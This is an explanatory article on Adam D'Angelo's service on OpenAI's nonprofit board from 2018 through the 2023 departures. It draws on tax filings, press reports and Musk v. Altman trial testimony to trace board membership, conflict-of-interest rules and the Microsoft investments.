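# Adam D'Angelo on OpenAI's nonprofit board, from his appointment in 2018 to the departures of 2023

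## The board D'Angelo joined in 2018

Adam D'Angelo is an American software engineer who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora in 2009 and has sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit since April 2018. OpenAI, now best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, OpenAI Inc. It later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, so the nonprofit's directors came to oversee one of the world's most valuable technology companies. In November 2023, D'Angelo and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board.

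Little of the board's work is public. The available information comes from OpenAI's posts, its yearly tax filings, press reports, and documents and testimony from a 2026 lawsuit. These sources sometimes conflict even on who was a director.

### A board without shareholders

A nonprofit's board has much the same jobs as a company's. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget, sets senior pay and oversees the accounts. A company's shareholders elect the directors, can vote them out and can sue them in the company's name, but a US nonprofit has no owners and may not distribute its surplus to private individuals. Its directors owe the nonprofit and its charitable purpose a duty of care (to inform themselves and take the work seriously) and a duty of loyalty (to put the organisation ahead of their own interests). The main outside enforcer of these duties is the state attorney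 general. OpenAI Inc. was a Delaware corporation with its office in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of both Delaware and California had authority over it.

In its Form 990 for 2018, OpenAI gave its purpose as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A Form 990 is the public return that a US nonprofit files with the tax authority each year, listing its directors, their weekly hours and their pay. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces the data from this one. OpenAI answered no when asked whether members, stockholders or anyone else could elect or appoint directors, and no when asked whether any of the board's decisions needed such people's approval. (Siviq labels the second answer "Key decisions subject to board approval", which reverses the question.) The directors therefore chose their own colleagues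 and successors, and nobody above them could overrule a vote.

The outside investors who arrived with the capped-profit company in 2019 got no seat on the board, as The Economist pointed out in *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*, after the board dismissed Altman in 2023. OpenAI's charter charges the directors with representing the interests of "humanity", which cannot vote or sue. Unless an attorney general stepped in, only the directors could check one another.

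That makes it somewhat important how they handled conflicts of interest, meaning situations in which a director's outside business or investment could conflict with their duty to the nonprofit. OpenAI reported on the 2018 form that it had a written policy, that the people it covered made annual disclosures, and that a committee of disinterested directors set executive pay. In the space for explaining how it monitored and enforced the policy, OpenAI wrote that its chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of the policy each year and answered their questions, but it did not describe any enforcement.

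### From two co-chairs to six directors

The main guide to the board's early membership is John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, for which he worked through archived web pages and tax filings the day after Altman's dismissal. When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, the board had two directors, Altman and Elon Musk, who were co-chairs. OpenAI's filing for 2016 adds Chris Clark, its first chief operating officer, and Jonathan Levy, its secretary and treasurer, though Loeber could not tell whether Levy was a director. By the end of 2017 the board had six members: Musk, Altman, Clark, the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Holden Karnofsky.

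Karnofsky's seat is the best documented, because Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind it, published its reasoning. Karnofsky was its executive director, and it had taken up the risks of advanced AI as one of its causes. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years. By comparison, OpenAI reported total revenue of $33.2 million for 2017. Karnofsky was to join the board and, jointly with one other director, oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. The grant was for general support, and Open Philanthropy said the case for it depended more on the partnership than on what the money would fund. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

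Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were already close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy's claim on the seat is less clear. OpenAI first approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* recalls Altman treating the seat as a friendly invitation, not as something to sell to close a deal. Karnofsky later spoke of a seat "for a few years", in an interview excerpted in the forum post *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*. OpenAI answered on the 2018 form that no outsider could appoint a director, which suggests that Open Philanthropy had an understanding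 about Karnofsky but no standing right to fill the seat. This inference rests on a single yes-or-no answer, and OpenAI may have filled in the form loosely.

### Musk's exit

OpenAI announced Musk's departure on 20 February 2018 in a post about new donors. OpenAI (2018) wrote that he would leave the board but continue to donate and advise. The only reason it gave was that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict". It named the remaining directors as Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman, and promised to add another soon and more over time. Clark was no longer among them, and Loeber could not establish when he had left. OpenAI's tax form lists Musk with the note "Resigned 22118", presumably meaning 21 February, the day after the post.

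Journalists later gave another explanation. Fortune (2023) cited both the Tesla conflict and reports of a power struggle, and Loeber refers to reporting that Musk proposed to take over the laboratory and the others turned him down. The fullest sworn account comes from Musk v. Altman, a federal civil trial in Oakland in spring 2026, in which Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. On 18 May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

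According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse, Altman told the jury that when the founders discussed adding a for-profit company, Musk felt strongly that he "needed to have total control over it initially". Altman said Musk first suggested taking 90 per cent of the equity and later asked for less, but always for a majority. When the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Altman said, Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. Ruwitch (2026) gives the same outline in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, written for NPR: Musk wanted control of the for-profit, the other founders opposed this, and he left the board in 2018. Altman also said Musk's departure had lifted morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach.

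Altman was a defendant, and this account helped his case. Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity and objected only to what he called "stealing the charity". The verdict was based on the filing deadline, so it did not settle which account was correct.

The Tesla explanation and the control explanation may both be true. OpenAI's post mentioned the conflict of interest but not the argument over control. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified that Musk discussed his departure at a staff meeting in February 2018 and indicated that he would start his own effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work) and compete with OpenAI for engineers. Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, so he is not a neutral witness either. But if Musk had lost an argument over control and planned to build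 the same technology elsewhere, he did have a conflict of interest.

Musk had been OpenAI's main funder and had put $38 million into it in its first years. His exit left a board of four, made up of three OpenAI leaders and one outsider, Karnofsky.

### D'Angelo's appointment

D'Angelo was another outsider, and AI research was not his field. As an engineer at Facebook, he built the initial infrastructure for the news feed and for targeting and delivering advertisements, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Adam D'Angelo*, and then led the team behind Facebook Platform. He became the company's first chief technology officer, left in 2008, and founded Quora the next year with Charlie Cheever, a former Facebook colleague. By 2018 he had spent about nine years building and running a company.

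Loeber dates D'Angelo's arrival on the board to 24 April 2018, two months after Musk left. No announcement by OpenAI has come to light, so there is no stated reason for choosing him. Loeber treats this as the appointment OpenAI had promised in February. That may be right, but Loeber also has Reid Hoffman joining the board in March, and the promise could just as well have referred to Hoffman.

On joining, D'Angelo called work on AI "with safety in mind" "both important and under-appreciated". The source for this remark is weak: Today in the Markets' *Who were the OpenAI board members that sacked Sam Altman?*, an unsigned repost of a news article. The same article reports that in November 2023 neither investors nor staff could explain how the board at the time had come to be appointed.

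Altman and D'Angelo had known each other in business for at least four years. In *Quora in the next YC batch*, Altman (2014), who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced that the firm would invest in Quora and take it into its summer programme. This was an experiment, since Y Combinator had never funded a company so close to Quora's stage, and one reason Altman gave was that "Adam D'Angelo is awesome". In 2017 he said people consistently brought up D'Angelo when discussing the smartest chief executives in Silicon Valley. No public document shows who proposed D'Angelo for the board, though it may well have been Altman.

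D'Angelo joined the board about two weeks after OpenAI published its Charter, the statement of principles that The Economist later cited on the directors' duty to humanity. The reference site Timelines dates the Charter to 9 April 2018, and The Next Web (2018) reported on it the following day. In its February post, OpenAI had promised a new director and, in the coming months, a statement of its principles. It had also said it wanted more donors because its "next phase" meant spending much more on staff and computing power, so D'Angelo arrived as OpenAI was beginning to need far more money than it had.

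He still holds the seat. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, and OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him as one of its ten independent directors, who serve with Altman. He stepped down as Quora's chief executive in November 2026 and became its executive chair. Quora welcomed his successor, John Peacock, on its blog.

### Counting the board of 2018

Three other people joined around the same time, and Loeber found no announcement for any of them. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, was also a donor, and OpenAI had thanked him in the February post for significantly increasing his contribution. Sue Yoon had been an entrepreneur in residence at First Round, another investment firm, and went on to lead robotics projects at Google. Loeber took the dates for both from their LinkedIn profiles. He could not find when or how Tasha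 McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined, but she appears in the filing for 2018.

| Director | Joined | Basis for the date | In the 2018 Form 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | December 2015 | Loeber | Yes |
| Elon Musk | December 2015 | Loeber | Yes, as resigned |
| Holden Karnofsky | March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | By end of 2017 | Loeber, from the 2017 filing | Yes |
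| Ilya Sutskever | By end of 2017 | Loeber, from the 2017 filing | Yes |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 | LinkedIn, via Loeber | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | 24 April 2018 | Loeber | Yes |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 | LinkedIn, via Loeber | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | By end of 2018 | Siviq | Yes |

The Form 990 that Clark signed in November 2019 almost settles who was on the board. OpenAI reported eight voting members, six of them independent, and marked eight people as directors. But one of those directors was Musk, who had resigned, which leaves seven.

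The totals fit if OpenAI counted Musk. The board would then have had eight members, six of them independent, since Brockman and Sutskever drew salaries from the laboratory. This is an inference, and it conflicts with the form's requirement to report the number of voting members at the end of the tax year, when Musk had been gone for ten months. The totals also fit if Hoffman had been on the board since March and OpenAI forgot to list him. The filing alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

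On both readings Altman has to count as independent, although OpenAI gave his title on the same form as "Dir/President". The tax authority uses a narrow test, based mainly on whether a director is paid as an officer or employee, or has certain reportable dealings with the nonprofit. Altman does not appear among the paid staff. In answer to a separate question on the form, OpenAI reported no family or business relationships between its directors. That question largely covers dealings within the tax year, so Y Combinator's 2014 investment in Quora would not ordinarily have come up.

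## The 2019 restructuring and the Microsoft partnership

D'Angelo had been a director for less than eleven months when OpenAI announced, on 11 March 2019, that it had set up a for-profit company called OpenAI LP. The plan went back at least to his first months on the board. In a brief filed in Musk v. Altman, OpenAI (2025) dated the decision to create a for-profit subsidiary to 2018. Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP in August of that year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the largely undisputed facts of the case in that ruling. It is the best single source on the money in this period, though she wrote nothing in it about how individual directors voted.

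OpenAI wanted outside capital because it had decided to grow much faster than it first planned. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) forecast spending billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Donations from 2016 to 2020 totaled only about $133.2 million. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from two years earlier (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). A charity has no shares to sell, so investors' money had to come in through a separate company.

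### OpenAI LP and the profit cap

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, and the limited partners share in the profits but do not manage it. OpenAI LP's limited partners were its investors and employees. OpenAI told them that the nonprofit itself was the general partner. But in its 2020 tax return OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit controlled the general partner, and the defendants in Musk's suit include a company named OpenAI GP, L.L.C., so the nonprofit presumably acted through that company.

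Investors and employees signed agreements stating that OpenAI LP's duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI put a notice about this in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. In notes to the 2020 return, which Siviq reproduces, OpenAI added that the partnership agreement ranked charitable purposes above profit and that contracts with the nonprofit had to be at arm's length or better. It acknowledged in the same note that it had no written policy on joint ventures.

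OpenAI then moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and its employees, into the for-profit, according to testimony that the judge cited. The nonprofit still reported 11 employees for 2020, some of whom split their week between the two organisations. In exchange for its assets, the nonprofit received a capped stake, in addition to its right to whatever remained after all capped stakes had reached their limits. OpenAI's response to the attorney general said the stake matched the assets' fair market value, based on an independent valuation that the board had commissioned.

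OpenAI negotiated the limit on returns with each limited partner in advance, and for the first round of investors it was 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the returns came to $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would get nothing from that stake unless the share exceeded $1 billion.

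The cap therefore cost investors nothing unless OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. An OpenAI representative testified that the limit for the whole partnership was "north of $250 billion", and that the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after that. Musk called the cap illusory. That description was reasonable in 2019, when OpenAI LP had about 100 employees and no commercial products, but it no longer is. By the end of the 2026 trial, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. That valuation is not money paid to investors, but it makes returns of $250 billion plausible.

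### The rules on stakes and voting

OpenAI listed eight directors in the announcement. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman worked for OpenAI LP, with Altman as chief executive. The five who did not were D'Angelo, Karnofsky, Hoffman, McCauley and Shivon Zilis, a technology investor who also worked for Musk.

Two rules gave directors like D'Angelo their influence. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, which OpenAI said included any decision to pay out money to investors or employees.

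With eight directors, a minority is at most three, so at least five had to be free of financial stakes. Only those directors could vote on a payout to investors. Assuming D'Angelo held no stake, he would have one of eight votes on ordinary business and one of as few as five on a payout. If only five directors were eligible and a simple majority was enough, three could refuse a payout.

OpenAI did not explain who would decide whether a question involved a conflict. The rules also applied only to stakes in the partnership. If a director had no stake but ran, or invested in, a company that bought from OpenAI or competed with it, the board had only its general conflict-of-interest policy.

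The board did apply that kind of policy at least once. Zilis testified about a proposed deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. Local News Matters (2026) reported that these interests were disclosed to the board and that neither man voted. Zilis was still uneasy, and called the deal "super out of left field".

OpenAI stated in a filing with the state of California that officers and a minority of directors held interests in the partnership. This matches the first rule but does not show whether D'Angelo was one of those directors.

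### Three tests of independence

People who call an OpenAI director "independent" may mean that the director does not work for OpenAI, holds no stake in it, or meets the tax authority's definition. The same person can meet one of these definitions but not another. Altman was an employee, but he took no equity in the for-profit, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board*, so he would be independent only in the second of these senses if the tax definition is set aside.

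Nonprofits must use the IRS's definition of an independent director on the Form 990, according to the agency's *Form 990 Part VI* guidance. Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Independent Voting Members of the Board* (2025) summarises the definition's four parts. An independent director is not paid as an officer or employee of the nonprofit or a related organisation, and receives no more than $10,000 from them as a contractor, not counting expenses and reasonable pay for serving on the board. The other two parts exclude directors who had reportable dealings with the nonprofit or a related organisation, or whose family did.

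OpenAI's nonprofit reported eight voting board members, four of them independent, in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020. It did not name the four but did report each director's pay and hours worked.

| Director, 2020 | Weekly hours, nonprofit and related organisations | Main reported pay | Independent for tax purposes? (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 40 | $55,108 | No |
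| Greg Brockman | 40 | $55,108 | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | 40 | $298,372 | No |
| Shivon Zilis | 10 | $200,000 | Probably not |
| Adam D'Angelo | 3 | None | Probably |
| Reid Hoffman | 3 | None | Probably |
| Holden Karnofsky | 3 | None | Probably |
| Tasha McCauley | 3 | None | Probably |

D'Angelo was probably one of the four independent directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not qualify because they all drew pay as staff from related organisations. (Altman had apparently counted as independent in 2018, when he drew no salary.) If Zilis's $200,000 also disqualified her, exactly four directors remain, including D'Angelo.

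This is an inference, and it is least certain about Zilis. Reasonable pay for board service does not count against a director, so she fails the test only if some of the money was for other work or was more than reasonable. But if she passed, one of the four unpaid directors must have failed, and none of them has an obvious reason to. OpenAI stated on the form that it had no reportable business transactions with directors, their families or companies they controlled. That leaves a small gap, because the answer covers only the nonprofit's own dealings and not those of OpenAI LP.

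### When Zilis joined

OpenAI's own records conflict on who the eighth director was in 2019. Its announcement included Zilis and left out Sue Yoon, who had joined the board the previous September. But Loeber found that the new homepage OpenAI launched the same day listed Yoon and not Zilis. Yoon was still on the website in November 2019, the month she left, according to her LinkedIn profile. OpenAI's tax return for 2019 also lists Yoon and not Zilis, who first appears in the return for 2020.

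The trial evidence favours the later date. Zilis testified that she joined in 2020 and served until 2023, and Fortune (2026) gives the same years. Judge Gonzalez Rogers described her as "an OpenAI board member and Musk employee" when discussing emails from September 2017, but no filing from that time lists her as a board member, and the judge may have been identifying her by a role she held later.

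Most likely, Zilis joined in 2020 and the announcement was wrong or premature. However, Brockman and Sutskever, who both sat on the board, helped write it. A footnote, apparently added later, repeats that the list "represents the board as of March 11, 2019". Zilis's testimony makes an error more likely but doesn't explain how two directors made it. The count under the voting rules is the same whichever woman held the seat, since neither was on OpenAI's staff.

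Zilis had advised OpenAI for years before she became a director, at first offering ten hours a week for free. After Musk left the board in 2018, she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with the other founders to keep information flowing, or start to distance herself. He preferred that she stay close. Altman later invited her onto the board, and she testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director.

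For 2020, OpenAI reported that she again worked ten hours a week, with her pay now at $200,000. In 2021, a related organisation paid her $100,000, according to ProPublica. D'Angelo received nothing in either year.

### Microsoft's three investments

Microsoft had been close to OpenAI since 2016, when it supplied discounted computing power in return for recognition as a sponsor. In March 2018, a few weeks before D'Angelo joined, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

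The judge's ruling gives the amount of each later investment and the most that Microsoft could get back.

| Date | Investment | Vehicle | Limit on Microsoft's return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | OpenAI LP | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | OpenAI LP | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | OpenAI Global, LLC | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

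By January 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion and could receive up to $92 billion. The multiples fell after the first round, as OpenAI had predicted. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives Microsoft's limit as up to 100 times its investment, but the figures in the ruling are far lower. In 2019 OpenAI had presented the cap as a multiple agreed in advance, but under the 2023 terms the limit grows by 20 per cent a year, roughly doubling every four years.

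Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and become the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and OpenAI LP. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. Four months before the agreement, OpenAI had announced that it was focusing on new technology, not commercial products. The 2021 and 2023 deals widened Microsoft's rights.

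In April 2020, between the first two deals, the nonprofit amended its certificate of incorporation. Its commitment to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" became a commitment to seek to distribute the technology for the public benefit, which is easier to reconcile with exclusive licences. The board, which had eight directors including D'Angelo, presumably approved the change.

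Microsoft did not get a seat on the nonprofit's board, though it later had a non-voting observer there for less than a year, until July 2024. According to OpenAI's published account of its structure in 2023, the board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which its Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That decision had great commercial value because OpenAI promised that licences to such technology would benefit the nonprofit and the rest of humanity, not investors.

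The rule that only directors without stakes could vote seems clearly to apply to a decision that a system counted as AGI, because that decision would cut investors off from the system. However, OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI in connection with the rule, and the judge did not discuss the AGI provision in her summary of the Microsoft agreements.

### How the directors voted

Zilis testified that she voted for the 2023 Microsoft agreement, which Musk's side called the theft of the charity. OpenAI's lawyer drew attention to her vote in cross-examination because she was close to Musk and the vote weakened his case.

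There is no comparable evidence for D'Angelo. His votes on OpenAI LP and the Microsoft deals do not appear in OpenAI's posts or tax returns, the judge's ruling or the press reports of Zilis's testimony. OpenAI has written that "the Board" created the for-profit, and he was a director at the time, but a board can act by majority. OpenAI reported on its 2020 tax return that it documented board meetings as they happened, so minutes of at least some of these votes should exist and may be among the trial exhibits.

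Hoffman's position was the most awkward. He was on OpenAI's board and, as The Next Web (2026) notes, also on Microsoft's when it first invested in OpenAI in 2019. His charitable foundation had also invested in OpenAI LP. OpenAI lists the foundation and Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's firm, as early investors, which fits Altman's statement to Musk that "Reid and Vinod" had led the first round.

The rules on stakes did not clearly cover any of this. A foundation's investment may not count as the director's own, and a seat on Microsoft's board is not a stake in OpenAI LP. The usual remedy would have been for Hoffman to recuse himself when either board discussed the other company, but the judge did not say in her ruling whether he did. Mascarenhas, in *Behind OpenAI Meltdown, Valley Heavyweight Reid Hoffman Calmed Microsoft Nerves*, describes him as an informal emissary between the two companies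 at critical moments. That role would have been useful to both, but one would not expect it of a director who kept his distance from the relationship.

Hoffman announced in March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board, and said that OpenAI had avoided conflicts to date, an assessment that included his own conduct (Malay Mail, 2023). His LinkedIn profile dates his exit to January, the month of the third deal, so he may not have been a director when the board voted on it.

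### Whether the rules could hold

The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that OpenAI guarded against pressure from investors but not from those it could not do without. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments under market pressure, partly because boards fear a takeover by a bidder who cares only about profit. OpenAI's structure dealt with that threat by giving investors no say over the board. But it also gave a share of future profits to its scarce researchers and to Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders", who have influence without votes because they can threaten to leave or to stop supplying OpenAI.

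The main evidence for this is Altman's return in November 2023, which came after employees threatened to resign and Microsoft offered to hire them. The advocacy group Public Citizen concluded that the nonprofit had become "the subordinate partner". Some Microsoft executives had taken a similar view earlier. Notes from a meeting they held in October 2020 include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge took to refer to OpenAI.

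The rules could also fail if directors did not know what was happening. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Helen Toner, who became a director in 2021, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said. In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft plans to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control. It is unclear from the judge's ruling whether D'Angelo and the other directors knew of these plans.

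OpenAI rejected this account in its response to the attorney general, writing that Microsoft had never controlled it, that the two had negotiated every agreement at arm's length, and that a majority of the nonprofit's board was independent. Investors knew that OpenAI might never make a profit and was free to put all its cash back into research. OpenAI said there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had backed Altman for the money. It argued more broadly that a laboratory without capital would have lost out to richer companies with no charitable mission, and its rules would then have protected nobody.

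Some of OpenAI's critics also think well of the 2019 structure. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, argued that the 2019 structure put the mission ahead of every commercial interest and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce this. This claim about legal force is compatible with the Harvard chapter, which is about bargaining power.

OpenAI's response also contains some of the better evidence for the critics. OpenAI told the attorney general that many potential investors had recently turned it down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change.

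## Arrivals and departures from 2021 to 2023

At the start of 2021 the board had eight directors, five of whom did not work for OpenAI. Two people joined that year and one left, which made nine. Three more left in the first half of 2023, and the board replaced none of them.

### Hurd, Toner and Karnofsky

OpenAI announced Will Hurd's appointment on 3 May 2021, writing that its goal "requires expertise in public policy as well as technology" (OpenAI, 2021). It is not known to have given a reason for appointing D'Angelo. Hurd, a Republican from Texas, had served three terms in the House of Representatives and co-written bipartisan legislation on a national AI strategy. He also had a degree in computer science and had worked for the CIA. A related organisation paid him $67,433 for 2021, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page of data from the nonprofit's tax returns.

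Helen Toner joined on 8 September 2021, according to Loeber. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, and had earlier worked at Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky left the board that autumn, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was starting Anthropic, a rival AI company, with her brother Dario and others. Loeber found no announcement of his departure made at the time. OpenAI took Karnofsky off the list of directors on its website between October and November and added Toner. If he was still a director when she joined, the board briefly had ten members. The 2021 tax return lists all ten names, but that only shows that each served at some point in the year.

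Loeber thinks Karnofsky picked Toner to take over his seat. One commenter on Loeber's timeline replied that Open Philanthropy's three-year arrangement with OpenAI had long since expired, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not forced the board to accept her. That conclusion is probably right. The board chose its own members, so Karnofsky's colleagues, including D'Angelo, would have had to vote for Toner or at least let the appointment pass.

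Citing three people familiar with the attempt, Metz, Mickle and Isaac wrote in The New York Times in November 2023 that a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to OpenAI's board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. Anthropic denied that its founders had tried to "oust" Altman when they left. D'Angelo was a director at the time, but the reporters did not describe how he or any other director responded.

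### No change in 2022

Loeber found no changes for 2022, but he wrote before he could see that year's tax return. The return confirms his finding, as OpenAI reported nine voting directors at the end of 2022 and named the same nine who had remained after Karnofsky left: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Hoffman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Zilis, Hurd and Toner.

OpenAI counted six of the nine directors as independent for tax purposes. Three of the nine were staff, so the six must be the others, including Zilis and Hurd, who each received $75,000 from a related organisation. Between 2020 and 2022, Zilis's reported hours fell from ten a week to three, and her pay fell from $200,000 to $75,000. By 2022 the money therefore looks like an ordinary director's fee, which does not count against independence.

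The board had to decide that year whether to keep Zilis. She had twins with Musk in 2021 and had agreed with him to keep his paternity confidential. Zilis testified that she told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a media outlet warned her that it would publish the story (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), but Brockman testified that he first learned of it from media reports. Zilis said the board then considered her position and decided she could stay. "We actually had a board vote," Brockman testified (WIRED, *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*). D'Angelo was one of the nine directors at the time, but his vote has not become public.

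### The three exits of 2023

OpenAI's 2023 tax return lists a date for each board departure that year. Its dates for Zilis and Hurd are weeks earlier than the ones Loeber gives.

| Director | Last day, per the 2023 return | Other dates | Directors remaining | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | 6 February | January (LinkedIn); announced in March | 8 | 5 |
| Shivon Zilis | 25 February | 23 March (Loeber) | 7 | 4 |
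| Will Hurd | 31 May | 13 July (Loeber) | 6 | 4 |

Altman signed the tax return in November 2024, well after the events, but one would expect a tax return to give formal resignation dates. The later dates may be when the resignations became public. If Hoffman served until 6 February, he was probably still a director when the board approved Microsoft's January investment.

Hoffman said he was leaving to avoid conflicts of interest. His firm, Greylock, was funding companies, such as the presentation generator Tome, that paid to use OpenAI's tools. In his post, quoted by NECN, he asked whether his seat might "potentially look like it's leading to differential economic advancement". He presented his departure as a precaution against future trouble for OpenAI and for Greylock's companies. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which makes a chatbot called Pi.

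Semafor gave a different account two days after Altman's dismissal. People familiar with the situation said that Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave, and that Hoffman was privately unhappy. Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people that the company was created largely to help its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment to Semafor, and Altman did not respond.

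One exhibit from the 2026 trial gives this account some support. *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reproduces a chat that included Brockman, in which someone complains that a man made "an uncareful decision" because he was so taken with being able to call himself a co-founder. The sender believed the man cared much more about OpenAI than about Inflection. This description fits Hoffman, though identifying him is an inference. The sender also suggested that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a soft promise not to back competitors. If the man was Hoffman, OpenAI's leaders were bothered by Inflection itself and not just by how Greylock's investments might look.

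The two accounts differ on whether Hoffman left willingly, but they are compatible on the reason, since Altman could have insisted on his departure because of the same conflict that Hoffman later announced. Hoffman spoke about OpenAI's board again at a WIRED conference in December 2023, where he said he still had no idea why the directors had dismissed Altman, according to International Business Times' *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure*.

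Zilis left because of Musk's plans for a competitor. Trial testimony indicated that Altman had discovered Musk was preparing a rival AI venture and recruiting OpenAI's staff. In February 2023 Zilis texted a friend that she had to resign from the board because Musk's "effort has become well known". The timing matches the date in the tax return. WIRED and Wang both write that she left after Musk launched his company, xAI, but her message suggests that she left while he was still planning it.

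Before the trial, outsiders could only guess why Zilis had left the board. A commenter on Loeber's timeline came closer to the truth by pointing to Musk's growing public criticism of OpenAI. Others speculated that she left because of her children with Musk, but the board had known about them since the previous July and had kept her on.

Hurd's exit is the least disputed. He said he needed to focus on politics and his campaign for president, which he abandoned in October 2023. The same commenter argued that he had to leave once he decided to run, because US charities may not take part in election campaigns. That rule applies to the charity, not to what its directors do as private citizens, so he could probably have stayed, though leaving was safer for both sides.

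### Why the seats stayed empty

D'Angelo joined the board in 2018, about two months after Musk left, but Hoffman's seat had been empty for more than nine months when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. The remaining directors could not agree on a replacement for Hoffman.

Metz and colleagues, citing two people familiar with the deliberations, reported that the board vetted four candidates for one position but failed to settle on any of them. They wrote that the stalemate deepened the division separating Altman and Brockman from the other directors.

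Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, interviewed dozens of people for her book *The Optimist*, and TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises her account. Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky OpenAI's models were. The board wanted to add an AI safety expert, but the directors were deadlocked for a year over whom to choose, and Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates, including Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. The digest is second-hand and misspells several names, so its details need some caution.

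If the deadlock lasted a year, it began in late 2022 or soon after, probably while the board still had nine members. The departures would then have made an existing disagreement more important, because each new director would have more influence on a smaller board.

It is also unclear how Altman and Brockman could have blocked a candidate. If a simple majority was enough, a candidate needed four of the six votes, and the other four directors could have supplied them. Perhaps Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman, which would have produced a three-three tie. The other four may also have disagreed among themselves, or the board may have wanted new directors to have unanimous support. Several people told Semafor that Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his dismissal, so he was not simply trying to keep the board small.

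Neither account includes D'Angelo's view of the candidates. Metz and colleagues place him on the other side from Altman only by implication, as one of the "other board members", and do not report that he supported or opposed anyone.

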